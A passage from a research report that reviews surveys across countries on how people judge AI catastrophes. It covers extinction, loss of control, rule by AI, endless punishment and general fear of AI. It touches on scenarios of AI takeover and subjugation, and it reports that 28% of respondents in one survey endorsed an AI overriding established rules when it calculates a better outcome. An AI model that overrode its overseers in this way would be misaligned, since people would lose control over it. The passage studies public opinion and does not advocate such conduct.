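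One principle, which the researchers call "Survival of the World", is that people living today should ensure that humanity and civilisation "do not cease to exist because of their actions". Its average score was 5.06, and its score varied less between countries than that of any other principle. The researchers group it with five others, including avoiding harm to future people and keeping nature and society clean, as "Survival Justice". They consider these six principles a core that people share across cultures. Support varied more for principles about fairness and wellbeing, such as ensuring that future people are as well off as we are.

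But participants in some countries gave high scores to almost everything, which complicates the comparison. The table compares the survival principle with the other principles in each country. The last column shows how many people found the survival principle a persuasive argument for banning a dangerous technology.

| Country | Score for survival | Average of all twelve | Rank of survival | Persuasive for a ban |
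|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.77 | 2nd | 26% |
| France | 5.01 | 4.79 | 2nd | 32% |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.35 | 3rd | 32% |
| China | 5.21 | 4.99 | 3rd | 37% |
| India | 5.13 | 5.19 | 9th | 36% |
| UAE | 5.25 | 5.28 | 7th | 33% |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.24 | 6th | 34% |

Indians rated survival higher than Americans did, but it ranked ninth among the principles in India and second in the United States. If Indians tend to give higher scores in general, survival matters less to them, relative to other duties to the future, than it does to Americans. Once each country's average is subtracted from its scores, survival no longer stands out as the principle on which countries differ least. It is safest to conclude that people in all seven countries strongly endorse survival, but it is much less clear whether they give it the same importance.

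The division into a shared core and a more variable remainder is also tentative. Hiromitsu and colleagues found no stable groups of principles when they analyzed all participants' answers together. The division comes partly from analyses of smaller samples and partly from a map of how similar the countries' average scores were. That map has only seven points, and Japan lies far from the rest.

The survey offers some evidence about the reasons people share for caring about the future. Keeping nature and society clean ranked first in six of the seven countries, and avoiding harm ranked first in the United States. Passing on the civilisation we inherited from our ancestors scored almost the same as survival. Maximising the total wellbeing of present and future people ranked only tenth overall, though its average of 4.84 was still high. So a campaigner explaining to people in these countries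 why humanity should continue might do better to talk about inheritance and harm than about trillions of happy lives. Ord's argument about failing our ancestors may appeal to more people than his argument about the size of the future. But participants judged what we owe to future generations, not what would make extinction bad, and some may have had different reasons for opposing it.

Endorsement of the survival principle is also an imperfect measure of how bad people think extinction would be. The principle concerns only what we might do, so it doesn't cover an asteroid strike. It also mentions civilisation as well as humanity, so someone could endorse it mainly because they dread a return to subsistence farming. And because participants rated principles rather than outcomes, we can't tell from their answers whether they think extinction would be worse than a permanent tyranny.

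The survey question closest to AI was about an advanced technology, with AI and nuclear technology as examples. Participants imagined that the technology would benefit people now but harm people in the future, and that their government wanted to ban its development. They then ticked every argument for the ban that they found persuasive. About a third ticked survival, and slightly more ticked avoiding harm. The share who found no argument persuasive ranged from 5% of Indians to 17% of Americans.

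Hiromitsu and colleagues report that many people who rejected every argument had nevertheless rated the principles highly. They think these people objected to the government's chosen measure, not to its goal of preventing humanity from destroying itself. This was clearest in a similar question about a tax to limit climate change, where 18% of those who rejected every argument mentioned tax in their comments, compared with 3% of the others.

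The participants in China, India and the UAE were also mostly urban and well educated. In China, 92% lived in cities, 85% had a degree, and only two of the 498 were over 64. The researchers adjusted for age, education and urban residence when they compared countries, but this can't show what people missing from the sample, such as elderly Chinese farmers, would have answered.

ORI's *The End of the World*, which the US National Science Foundation is funding until April 2028, may provide better evidence, at least for the United States. The project will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to study views of extinction and of catastrophes that might cause it. Its description calls the existing research "scanty" and allows that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. Comparing cultures would require similar work in many more countries. That work could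 start with the question about 80% and 100%, which takes a minute to answer. Schubert's team put it only to people in Britain and the United States and to a small group of activists.

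## Studies of attitudes to control over AI and to endless punishment

Psychologists have studied extinction in far more depth than loss of control, subjugation or extreme suffering. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI remain scarce. The few that exist mostly concern household helpers, politicians or the punishment of wrongdoers, so they give only indirect evidence of how bad people would think these outcomes are.

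### Control and connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, used a distinction from cultural psychology between people who see themselves mainly as separate individuals acting on their surroundings and people who see themselves as connected to their surroundings, which also act on them. The researchers expected the first outlook to make people want control over AI and the second to make them want a connection with it. They thought the first was more common among European Americans and the second among Chinese people, and that African Americans combined the two.

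In a pilot study, 373 participants chose between seven pictures of how much a person and the environment should ideally influence each other. The scale ran from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

The main study had 348 participants: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. Each read about a future AI that did one of six jobs: managing a home, looking after people's wellbeing, helping a team, teaching, protecting wildlife or finding errors on an assembly line. Participants then rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected to it. They also chose between nine pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with "little autonomy" and one with "autonomy". Ge and colleagues call qualities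 like autonomy, spontaneity and emotions "capacities to influence".

| Measure | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Share of variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preferred capacities to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The groups differed least on control. All three averages were well above the midpoint of 3, and Ge and colleagues note that the Chinese participants still wanted control. The answers also overlapped a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would care more about control than a randomly chosen European American roughly a third of the time.

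A tendency to avoid extreme answers could explain part of the gap on control, since it would pull a high average towards the midpoint. But it can't explain the gap on connection, because the European American average is below the midpoint and the Chinese average is above it. Comparing the two ratings within each group also avoids some of the problems with scales. European Americans rated control 1.6 points higher than connection, while Chinese participants rated them about equally.

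Participants differed more in their choices between descriptions. Among Chinese participants, 76% chose an AI with autonomy, compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans. When asked whether people or the AI should set the terms of their interactions, 52% of Chinese participants chose the AI, compared with 20% of each American group. Those who chose the AI may have been willing to give up control, or some may only have pictured an AI that starts conversations.

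The Chinese participants were 70% male and younger than the Americans. A third of the people recruited in China failed the attention checks, compared with 11% of the European Americans and 15% of the African Americans. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research in which being male, young and highly educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture mattered less. The differences between the groups remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI, but the researchers didn't adjust for education.

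*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people in Indonesia, India, Mexico, Brazil, Nigeria and Egypt saw an AI as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. On that question, at least, Japanese participants were closer to Germans than to Indonesians, so it would also be a mistake to treat the earlier results as a contrast between East and West.

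### From household AI to permanent loss of control

Ge and colleagues asked about something like an AI's freedom to make its own decisions. Loss of control, as defined in this report, is more like being unable to switch an AI off, whatever it does. People might want an AI to make its own decisions, and might hope to befriend it, while still wanting to be able to switch it off. A person who rates control over a wildlife AI 3 out of 5 could therefore still think it would be terrible if nobody could ever switch off the world's AI systems.

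Participants in the study who cared more about connection tended to care less about control, but the correlation was weak (−0.24), so many people presumably wanted both.

Preferences about everyday AI may be better evidence of how likely loss of control is than of how bad people would think it. Passive loss of control, through growing reliance on AI, might happen sooner in a society where people want AIs with autonomy and feelings, because people find it harder to switch off an AI they see as a friend than one they see as a tool. Ge and colleagues suggest that designers experiment with AIs that have "needs", to make the relationship more equal. People who liked such an AI could gradually come to depend on it even if they dreaded permanent loss of control as much as anyone else.

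These preferences might also affect how bad people think it would be to live under a kind AI. Someone who expects to be shaped by their surroundings may find it less degrading than Pettit would. But this is speculation, because the researchers didn't describe an AI that people couldn't overrule.

### Risk and harmony in a Chinese survey

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey in China about "Strong AI", meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in all respects. The survey received 1,032 valid responses from May to July 2021. Zeng and Sun posted it online and shared it through WeChat, a messaging app, so the participants were self-selected. About 29% worked in AI research or development, 27% in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% in other occupations. Young and middle-aged people with a link to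 AI made up much of the sample.

Most participants (68.4%) thought Strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans. Yet 77% thought it should be developed, and about 69% thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans. About 69% also thought humans were willing to coexist with it. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%.

Many participants must have held several of these views at once. If everyone answered every question, at least 37% thought Strong AI posed an existential risk and could also live in harmony with humans. At least 45% saw an existential risk and still wanted people to develop it. (Participants could skip questions, so the true minimums may be slightly different.)

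These beliefs are consistent if both are about what could happen. A person who thinks extinction has a 20% chance and harmony an 80% chance could answer yes to both questions. The outcome might also depend on what people do, and some participants said harmony would depend mainly on humans. Others may have thought there was plenty of time to make AI safe, since most participants did not expect Strong AI within ten years.

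A less reassuring possibility is that some participants thought humans could live in harmony with an AI that was in charge. The questions didn't specify who would have the final say, so "harmonious coexistence" could include Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" scenario. One participant might have counted that future as harmony and another as an existential risk.

The open answers show that at least some participants feared subjugation. Asked what risks Strong AI poses, participants most commonly described AI that humans can't control. Many mentioned unemployment and inequality, and some mentioned AI "controlling, enslaving, and ruling humans", "replacing humans" or "machine tyranny". The concerns of 63 participants with honours from Chinese scientific bodies included competition for resources and attacks by AI on people who don't share its ideology. Zeng and Sun don't report how many people gave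 each answer, but the answers show that fears of machine rule aren't confined to Western audiences. Song's impression that people in China panic less about AI could still be right, since people can recognise a risk without panicking.

Some Americans also combine hopeful and fearful beliefs about AI. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least 5% must have agreed with both. These two beliefs are harder to reconcile, though someone could hold both if they expected a person to use an obedient AI to kill everyone.

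### Rule by AI

Pollsters have asked more directly whether people want AI to govern them. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with algorithms. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that most Europeans liked the idea, although 69% of people in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed it. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), support was highest in China, at about 75%.

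The newspaper suggests that people might accept unelected rule by algorithm if it delivered good results. The Chinese figure may also reflect what people would be giving up, since someone who has never been able to vote out a national leader would lose less if an algorithm took over than a British voter would. Replacing "some" politicians is also much milder than subjugation, because the remaining ones could presumably bring the others back.

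A more recent American poll concerned a larger transfer of power, in which most human lawmakers would lose power and an advanced AI system would control the majority of public policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (November 2025) describes the survey of likely voters aged 18 to 39, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) gives fuller results: 41% supported the proposal and 49% opposed it, including 35% who strongly opposed it. In the same poll, 36% supported giving an AI the power to determine Americans' individual rights.

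The share of people willing to accept AI rule seems to depend heavily on the alternatives. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 8.4% wanted another person to do so. About half (49.7%) wanted to make the decision themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues.

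CIP also asked people to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. This is the closest question in these surveys to the case of the benevolent ruler. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That reason would still apply if the AI were kind, but about a third of participants did not say that AI should never make the rules, so not everyone shares it.

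Of these participants, 67% were under 35, most were urban and all were online, and CIP doesn't claim that they represent their countries. But British and Japanese respondents gave similar answers in another survey. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* (2025) reports that they were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines.

People can also think AI would govern better than politicians without wanting it to govern. In CIP's survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times as many as wanted an AI to decide. Agnew, CIP's research director, gives a similar figure (37%) for a comparison with people's own government. CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, gives 58% for a comparison with local elected representatives. Differences in wording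 or samples might explain this, but the gap is so large that it would be unwise to rely on any one of these figures. According to the same review, 28% of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

Dissatisfaction with existing governments probably explains some of the support for AI rule. In CIP's ninth round, 45.8% felt that their opinion mattered only "a little" or "not at all" in the setting most important to them. But feeling powerless doesn't necessarily make people want AI to take over. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read about human or AI decisions on tax, welfare and bail. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect their lives (5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7), yet 49.0% of answers favoured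 less AI in government and only 19.3% favoured more.

None of these polls specified that the AI would rule forever. A young American who supports government by AI may assume that voters could reverse the change at the next election. To learn what people think of subjugation, pollsters would have to specify that nobody could ever remove the AI, and then ask whether this would be better or worse than other outcomes.

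There is even less evidence about replacement by AI successors. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked readers who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of his twelve futures they preferred. The 14,866 respondents chose to take a survey that accompanied his book, so they don't represent any population. A person's favourite future also reveals little about which one they think is worst. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people in several countries whether it would be acceptable for conscious, well-meaning AIs to replace humanity, so we don't know how common successionism is among the general public.

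### A strict test of support for endless punishment

The survey evidence on extreme suffering comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which reports a survey of how many people think that some human beings deserve to suffer forever. The survey covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the analysis used the answers of the 1,084 who met its standards for data quality.

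To pass their strict test, a participant had to do all of the following:

1. Agree that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever (at least 5 on a 7-point scale).
2. Choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain. The other ten options included "Not at all", "Minutes" and "Millions of years".
3. Say that at least 1% of all people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever.

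One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so the third condition excludes anyone who was thinking only of Hitler and a few others. In other versions of the test, the researchers replaced the statement about hell with one about wanting, or being willing to create, a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever. Those versions gave similar or slightly lower figures.

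| | US and UK | Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that we should create hell | 18–20% | 51% | 51–57% |
| Passed the strict test | 11–14% | 11% | 19–25% |

A co-author later gave figures of about 16–19% for China across different versions of the test, and about 10–14% for the United States. China was therefore near the bottom of the higher group.

Religion doesn't easily explain the pattern. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet more Chinese participants than Americans passed the test. Pakistan, Turkey and Saudi Arabia are all mostly Muslim, but Pakistan was in the lower group. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has advocated building a hell with technology, and they think most theologians would consider the idea blasphemous.

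Recruitment may explain some of the differences. The American and British participants in these figures came from one online platform, and those in the other four countries from another. In the United States, where the researchers tried both, 39% of participants from the first platform were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from the second. The samples were also small, averaging about 180 people per country after filtering, so even with random sampling each percentage could easily be off by five or six points.

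### Could careless answers explain the result?

The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. On separate pages, participants also said what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives and what percentage deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers excluded those whose two answers added up to more than 110%, allowing a margin for bad arithmetic. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed all these checks.

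In a table of 2,980 largely unfiltered responses to the survey, a quarter of Chinese participants had apparently said that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal, unbearable pain. When a reader pointed this out, an author replied that the table included many inattentive people. After filtering, a quarter of Chinese answers were 10% of humanity or more. The reader then objected that the filtered answers from China might still be less reliable if Chinese participants had been so much less careful than Americans and Britons.

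Another author replied that people who clicked at random would be very unlikely to pass the strict test. This seems right. A random clicker would have a three in seven chance of agreeing about hell and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost always set the slider to 1% or higher. They would therefore pass about 4% of the time, far less often than participants in any of the six countries did.

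But careless participants don't always click at random. "Forever" was the last of the eleven options, so someone who agreed with everything and always chose the last or highest answer would pass the test every time. The researchers also suspect that some people who were reading quickly took the question about hell to be asking whether they disliked evil people.

The author also pointed out that the share who passed barely changed when the researchers removed the attention checks and included everyone who had reached the questions. This is good evidence against random clicking, because adding two thousand random answers would have lowered the figures towards 4%. But it also means that the excluded participants passed about as often as those the researchers kept. The check doesn't show whether many of the excluded people were giving their real opinions or careless people tended to give the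 same extreme answers as sincere ones.

A stricter filter kept only 748 people, who among other things had written comments showing that they took the survey seriously. Their results were similar but somewhat less punitive, so inattention probably inflates the figures slightly but doesn't fully explain them. It would help to interview some of the people who passed the filter about whether they stand by their answers.

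### A hell for other people

Even if the true figures are half as high, 5–10% of people in these countries may support something that meets the definition of an extreme suffering outcome, which suffering-focused philosophers consider the worst possible future. Some of these respondents would deliberately create it for people they think deserve it.

They might still be horrified if an AI tormented billions of innocent people. Their judgement depends on who suffers and why, which descriptions of extreme suffering outcomes often leave out. A survey that simply described billions of people in endless agony could find almost universal agreement that this would be terrible, and miss the people who would approve if the victims were guilty. The direct test described earlier would therefore need two versions of its extreme suffering outcome, one with innocent victims and one with victims whom a government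 has condemned for terrible crimes.

Agreement that only evil people should suffer forever would not protect against such a future, because two hostile groups could each count the other as evil. In the filtered sample, a quarter of participants thought that at least 7% of humanity, or about 560 million people, deserve unbearable pain forever, but they may not have had the same people in mind.

This outcome doesn't require any loss of control either, because a dictator could order an obedient AI to build a place of endless punishment. The researchers think the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse AI this way, rather than from AI with goals of its own. In their survey, support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism, and at 0.37 with the view that society should always adhere to the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not others agree. These correlations are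 modest, but they suggest that the people most willing to create such a place may also be among the least willing to compromise about it.

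## International polls on what people fear from AI

Pollsters reach far more countries than the psychologists who study control and punishment, but most ask what people expect from AI or how it makes them feel. They rarely ask how bad an outcome would be. In 2026, the answers varied widely between countries, with people in rich English-speaking countries among the most pessimistic and people in China among the most hopeful.

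### AI that takes control

In June 2026, the British research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. It covered Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, Britain and the United States, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, but not China. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

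Common concerns about AI itself included job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many of the 18,000 respondents described futures in which AI "takes control". This suggests that the fear isn't confined to specialists, although "many" could still be a small percentage.

An AI that "takes control" could lead to many outcomes, so these answers don't show whether respondents feared extinction, subjugation or something milder.

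Respondents also said whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) lists AI's consumption of resources, the automation of jobs and misinformation among Americans' growing worries. A person can be very pessimistic about AI for those reasons without ever thinking about extinction.

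### The risk that AI will "destroy humanity"

Public First asked about the end of humanity more directly in a poll for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI would "destroy humanity".

In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that an average of 12% across the countries thought this was almost certain. The share was higher among Americans. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 Americans polled called it "almost certain", while 20% called the risk "significant"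 and 26% "moderate".

These figures look very high next to those from surveys in which people typed a number. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' comparison with China gave extinction from any cause a 5% chance within a century, and in the 2018 survey only 13% of participants put it at 50% or more. It would be strange if a larger share of Americans were almost certain of extinction from AI alone.

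One explanation is that people answer differently in words than in numbers. "Moderate" comes between "significant" and "very low", so it is an easy choice for someone with no firm opinion, and it could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. The Politico question also seems to have had no deadline, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2900 could answer "almost certain" and still give 0% for the next hundred years. "Destroy humanity" is vague too, since some people might use it for the collapse of civilisation, or even for damage to social life.

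The timing probably also affected the results, since Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, had just called for slower development of advanced AI. About half of the Americans in the poll thought industry leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that the results fit the usual pattern of a technology panic, according to Digi24. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expects their fear to fade as they gain experience.

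Respondents' priorities didn't simply follow their estimates of the risk. Across the six countries, support for pausing the development of more powerful AI ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 31–40% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that other countries would carry on regardless. Nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53% would rather fall behind and put safety first.

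Americans' answers also depend on what else the pollster mentions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out two weeks later, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

### Jobs in rich and poor countries

The widest evidence on jobs comes from *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked people in 37 countries and territories whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer over the next 20 years. It interviewed 42,151 adults outside the United States between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and surveyed several thousand Americans separately. In 34 of the 37 places, people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more. A median of 46% expected fewer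 jobs, 9% expected more and 25% were unsure, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*.

In the same survey, people said how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", to quote the American questionnaire in Pew Research Center (2026). They could answer that they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. This table, with figures from Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), compares the medians for 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries:

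| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Heard or read nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

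People in richer countries were much more likely to expect job losses, but only somewhat more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. They were no less likely to be mainly excited. The survey did not include China, so it can't be used to compare China with the United States.

In South Korea, expecting AI to cause job losses is clearly different from being worried about AI. Rediff's *Who Fears AI Most?* (2026) reports that 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, level with Australia at the top of its list. Yet 61% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 21% said they were mainly excited, which leaves at most 18% who were mainly concerned. A South Korean might expect machines to replace many workers and welcome it because the country's workforce is shrinking.

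People can also expect mass job losses without feeling threatened themselves. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that between 45% and 66% of people in each country thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 16–27% of workers were worried about their own job. So when a newspaper reports that most people "fear" AI will take jobs, many of them may only expect other people to lose their jobs.

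### Americans and Chinese people in Gallup's survey

Gallup, another American polling company, has asked about feelings in more detail. Working with Microsoft, it has so far surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries and plans to cover 140. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

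By coincidence, Pew's count of places where people were more likely to expect job losses than job gains was also 34 of 37. The two lists of countries differ, but the same person could easily belong to both majorities. A Nigerian student might be curious about AI, use it for her coursework and expect it to put typists out of work. An editor could present one survey as evidence of global optimism and the other as evidence of global fear.

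Gallup found that worry about AI was highest in the West. Among people who had heard of AI, 74% of Americans were worried, followed by 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in Britain, 61% in New Zealand and 60% in Ireland, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. In the US, 36% thought AI would help their country, compared with 93% in China.

This gap is large, but it concerns whether AI will do good, not which disasters would be worst. A Chinese engineer could be sure that AI will help China and also think that losing control of it would be terrible. In Zeng and Sun's survey, most Chinese participants believed that Strong AI would pose an existential risk, and most still wanted people to develop it.

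### Awareness, hope and trust

The *Hindustan Times* suggests that people in poorer countries may worry less about AI than people in rich ones because they know less about it. As evidence, it notes that American concern grew from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2026, while Americans were also becoming more aware of AI. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that, across countries, GDP per person correlates more strongly with awareness of AI (0.74) than with expecting job losses (0.60).

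Awareness must explain some of the gap, because people can't have much of an opinion about something they have never heard of. In India, 39% had heard nothing about AI, and 35% were unsure how it would affect jobs. Of all Indians, 29% expected fewer jobs, 21% expected more and 12% expected little difference, compared with 71%, 5% and 10% of Americans. Among people who gave one of these three answers, 47% of Indians and 83% of Americans expected fewer jobs, so excluding everyone else narrows the gap only from 42 percentage points to 36.

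Knowing about AI is an even weaker explanation for general concern, because in many countries well-informed people are less worried than their neighbours. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Gallup found a similar pattern with use. People in some countries where AI use is high are among the most worried, but daily users in those countries worry least. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, as saying that nobody knows which causes which. Using AI might reassure people, or people who already trust it might use it more.

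Chilson may be right that experience reduces fear in an individual, but a whole country won't necessarily become less afraid as AI spreads. Americans have had more exposure to AI than most people, including to news reports in which people who build it warn that it could end all life on Earth.

Economic hope is another plausible explanation. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to expectations that AI will bring growth and opportunity, whereas many people in rich countries have office jobs that AI might take. This is consistent with the 21% of Indians who expected more jobs, compared with 5% of Americans. But it explains excitement about AI less well, because the medians were almost the same in middle-income and high-income countries (13% and 14%). Outside India, people in poorer countries may be less worried about AI without being much more hopeful.

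Income alone can't explain the differences between countries. Singapore is rich, but fewer people there expected job losses than its wealth would predict. In Gallup's survey, Bangladeshis were slightly less likely than Americans to think AI would help their country, although Bangladesh is among the poorer countries surveyed.

Trust in government may also affect how much people worry about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found in 25 countries that enthusiasm about AI was associated with trust in one's own country to regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. People who expect the authorities to stop an AI system before it does serious damage have less reason to worry, however bad they think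 the damage would be.

But some people may give positive answers to every question about AI, which would produce the same pattern. Bangladesh is again puzzling. The *Hindustan Times* reports that Bangladeshis are extremely confident in their country's ability to regulate AI, yet few in Gallup's survey expected AI to help. Many may simply not have known.

In China, it is hard to tell trust in AI from caution about disagreeing with the government. The government promotes AI as a national project, so asking people whether AI will help the country is close to asking whether the government is right, and some may prefer to say yes. A list experiment, which lets people hide their individual answers, could show how many. Caution alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

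Worry about AI can also come from stress in other parts of people's lives. Egypt and Palestine were the only places besides the United States where negative feelings outweighed positive ones, and Diego-Rosell suggests that people already under stress may react more negatively to a new technology. Someone living through a war might say they are worried about almost anything, and he adds that Gallup's data can't show how much of the reaction is to AI itself.

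### Samples and values

Online polls in poor countries reach mostly young, educated people in cities, which could make countries appear to differ when they don't. In 15 of the countries Pew surveyed, people over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI, and people with less education tended to be more concerned. An online poll that missed these groups would make people in a poor country seem less concerned than they are.

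Online polls would have the opposite bias on jobs. In many middle-income countries, people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them were unsure. An online poll would therefore overstate fears about jobs there and understate the gap between rich and poor countries. Pew still found the gap in samples that clearly included people with little connection to technology (nearly four in ten Indians had heard nothing about AI).

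The remaining possibility is that people in different countries have different values. If Americans worried more because they thought catastrophes were worse, they should be more likely than Chinese people to call extinction bad. But about seven in ten people called it bad in each of Coleman and colleagues' small samples. Other values might still contribute. The European Americans in Ge and colleagues' study cared more about control over AI than the Chinese participants did, which could make them worry more about a machine that acts independently.

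Recent changes in opinion also suggest that worry about AI doesn't depend mainly on values. The share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% to 55% between 2024 and 2026. In Sweden, concern among all adults rose nine points in a single year. People's basic values seldom change that fast, but news, job markets and the technology have changed a lot.

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), the psychologist Mengchen Dong and her colleagues tested an explanation that combines values and beliefs. They asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how much they would fear AI as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. They also asked which traits each role requires, such as warmth, sincerity, fairness and competence, and how far AI could have those traits.

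People feared AI more in a given role when they saw a greater mismatch between what the role requires and what AI could offer. This mismatch also helped predict how fear varied between countries. For example, people in two countries might agree that AI can be competent but never sincere. If people in one country think a judge mainly has to be competent, and people in the other think a judge has to be sincere, only the second group would have much reason to fear AI judges. People in two countries could also agree about what a judge needs but disagree about whether a machine can be sincere, which would be a disagreement about facts.

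Fear was highest on average in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, so these results don't follow the usual division between rich and poor countries. India was among the most fearful countries in this study but among the less worried ones in Pew's. People there who don't expect AI to reduce the number of jobs may still fear having a machine sentence people in court.

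The study is limited in what it can tell us about fear of catastrophes. It found only an association, so people who already dislike the idea of an AI priest might decide afterwards that AI lacks sincerity. It also covered AI doing jobs under more or less normal conditions, and a superintelligent system could kill everyone without being bad at any of the six jobs.

### Elite students in Beijing

A survey of Chinese students shows how much a ranking depends on the options listed. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious in China, and 78% agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

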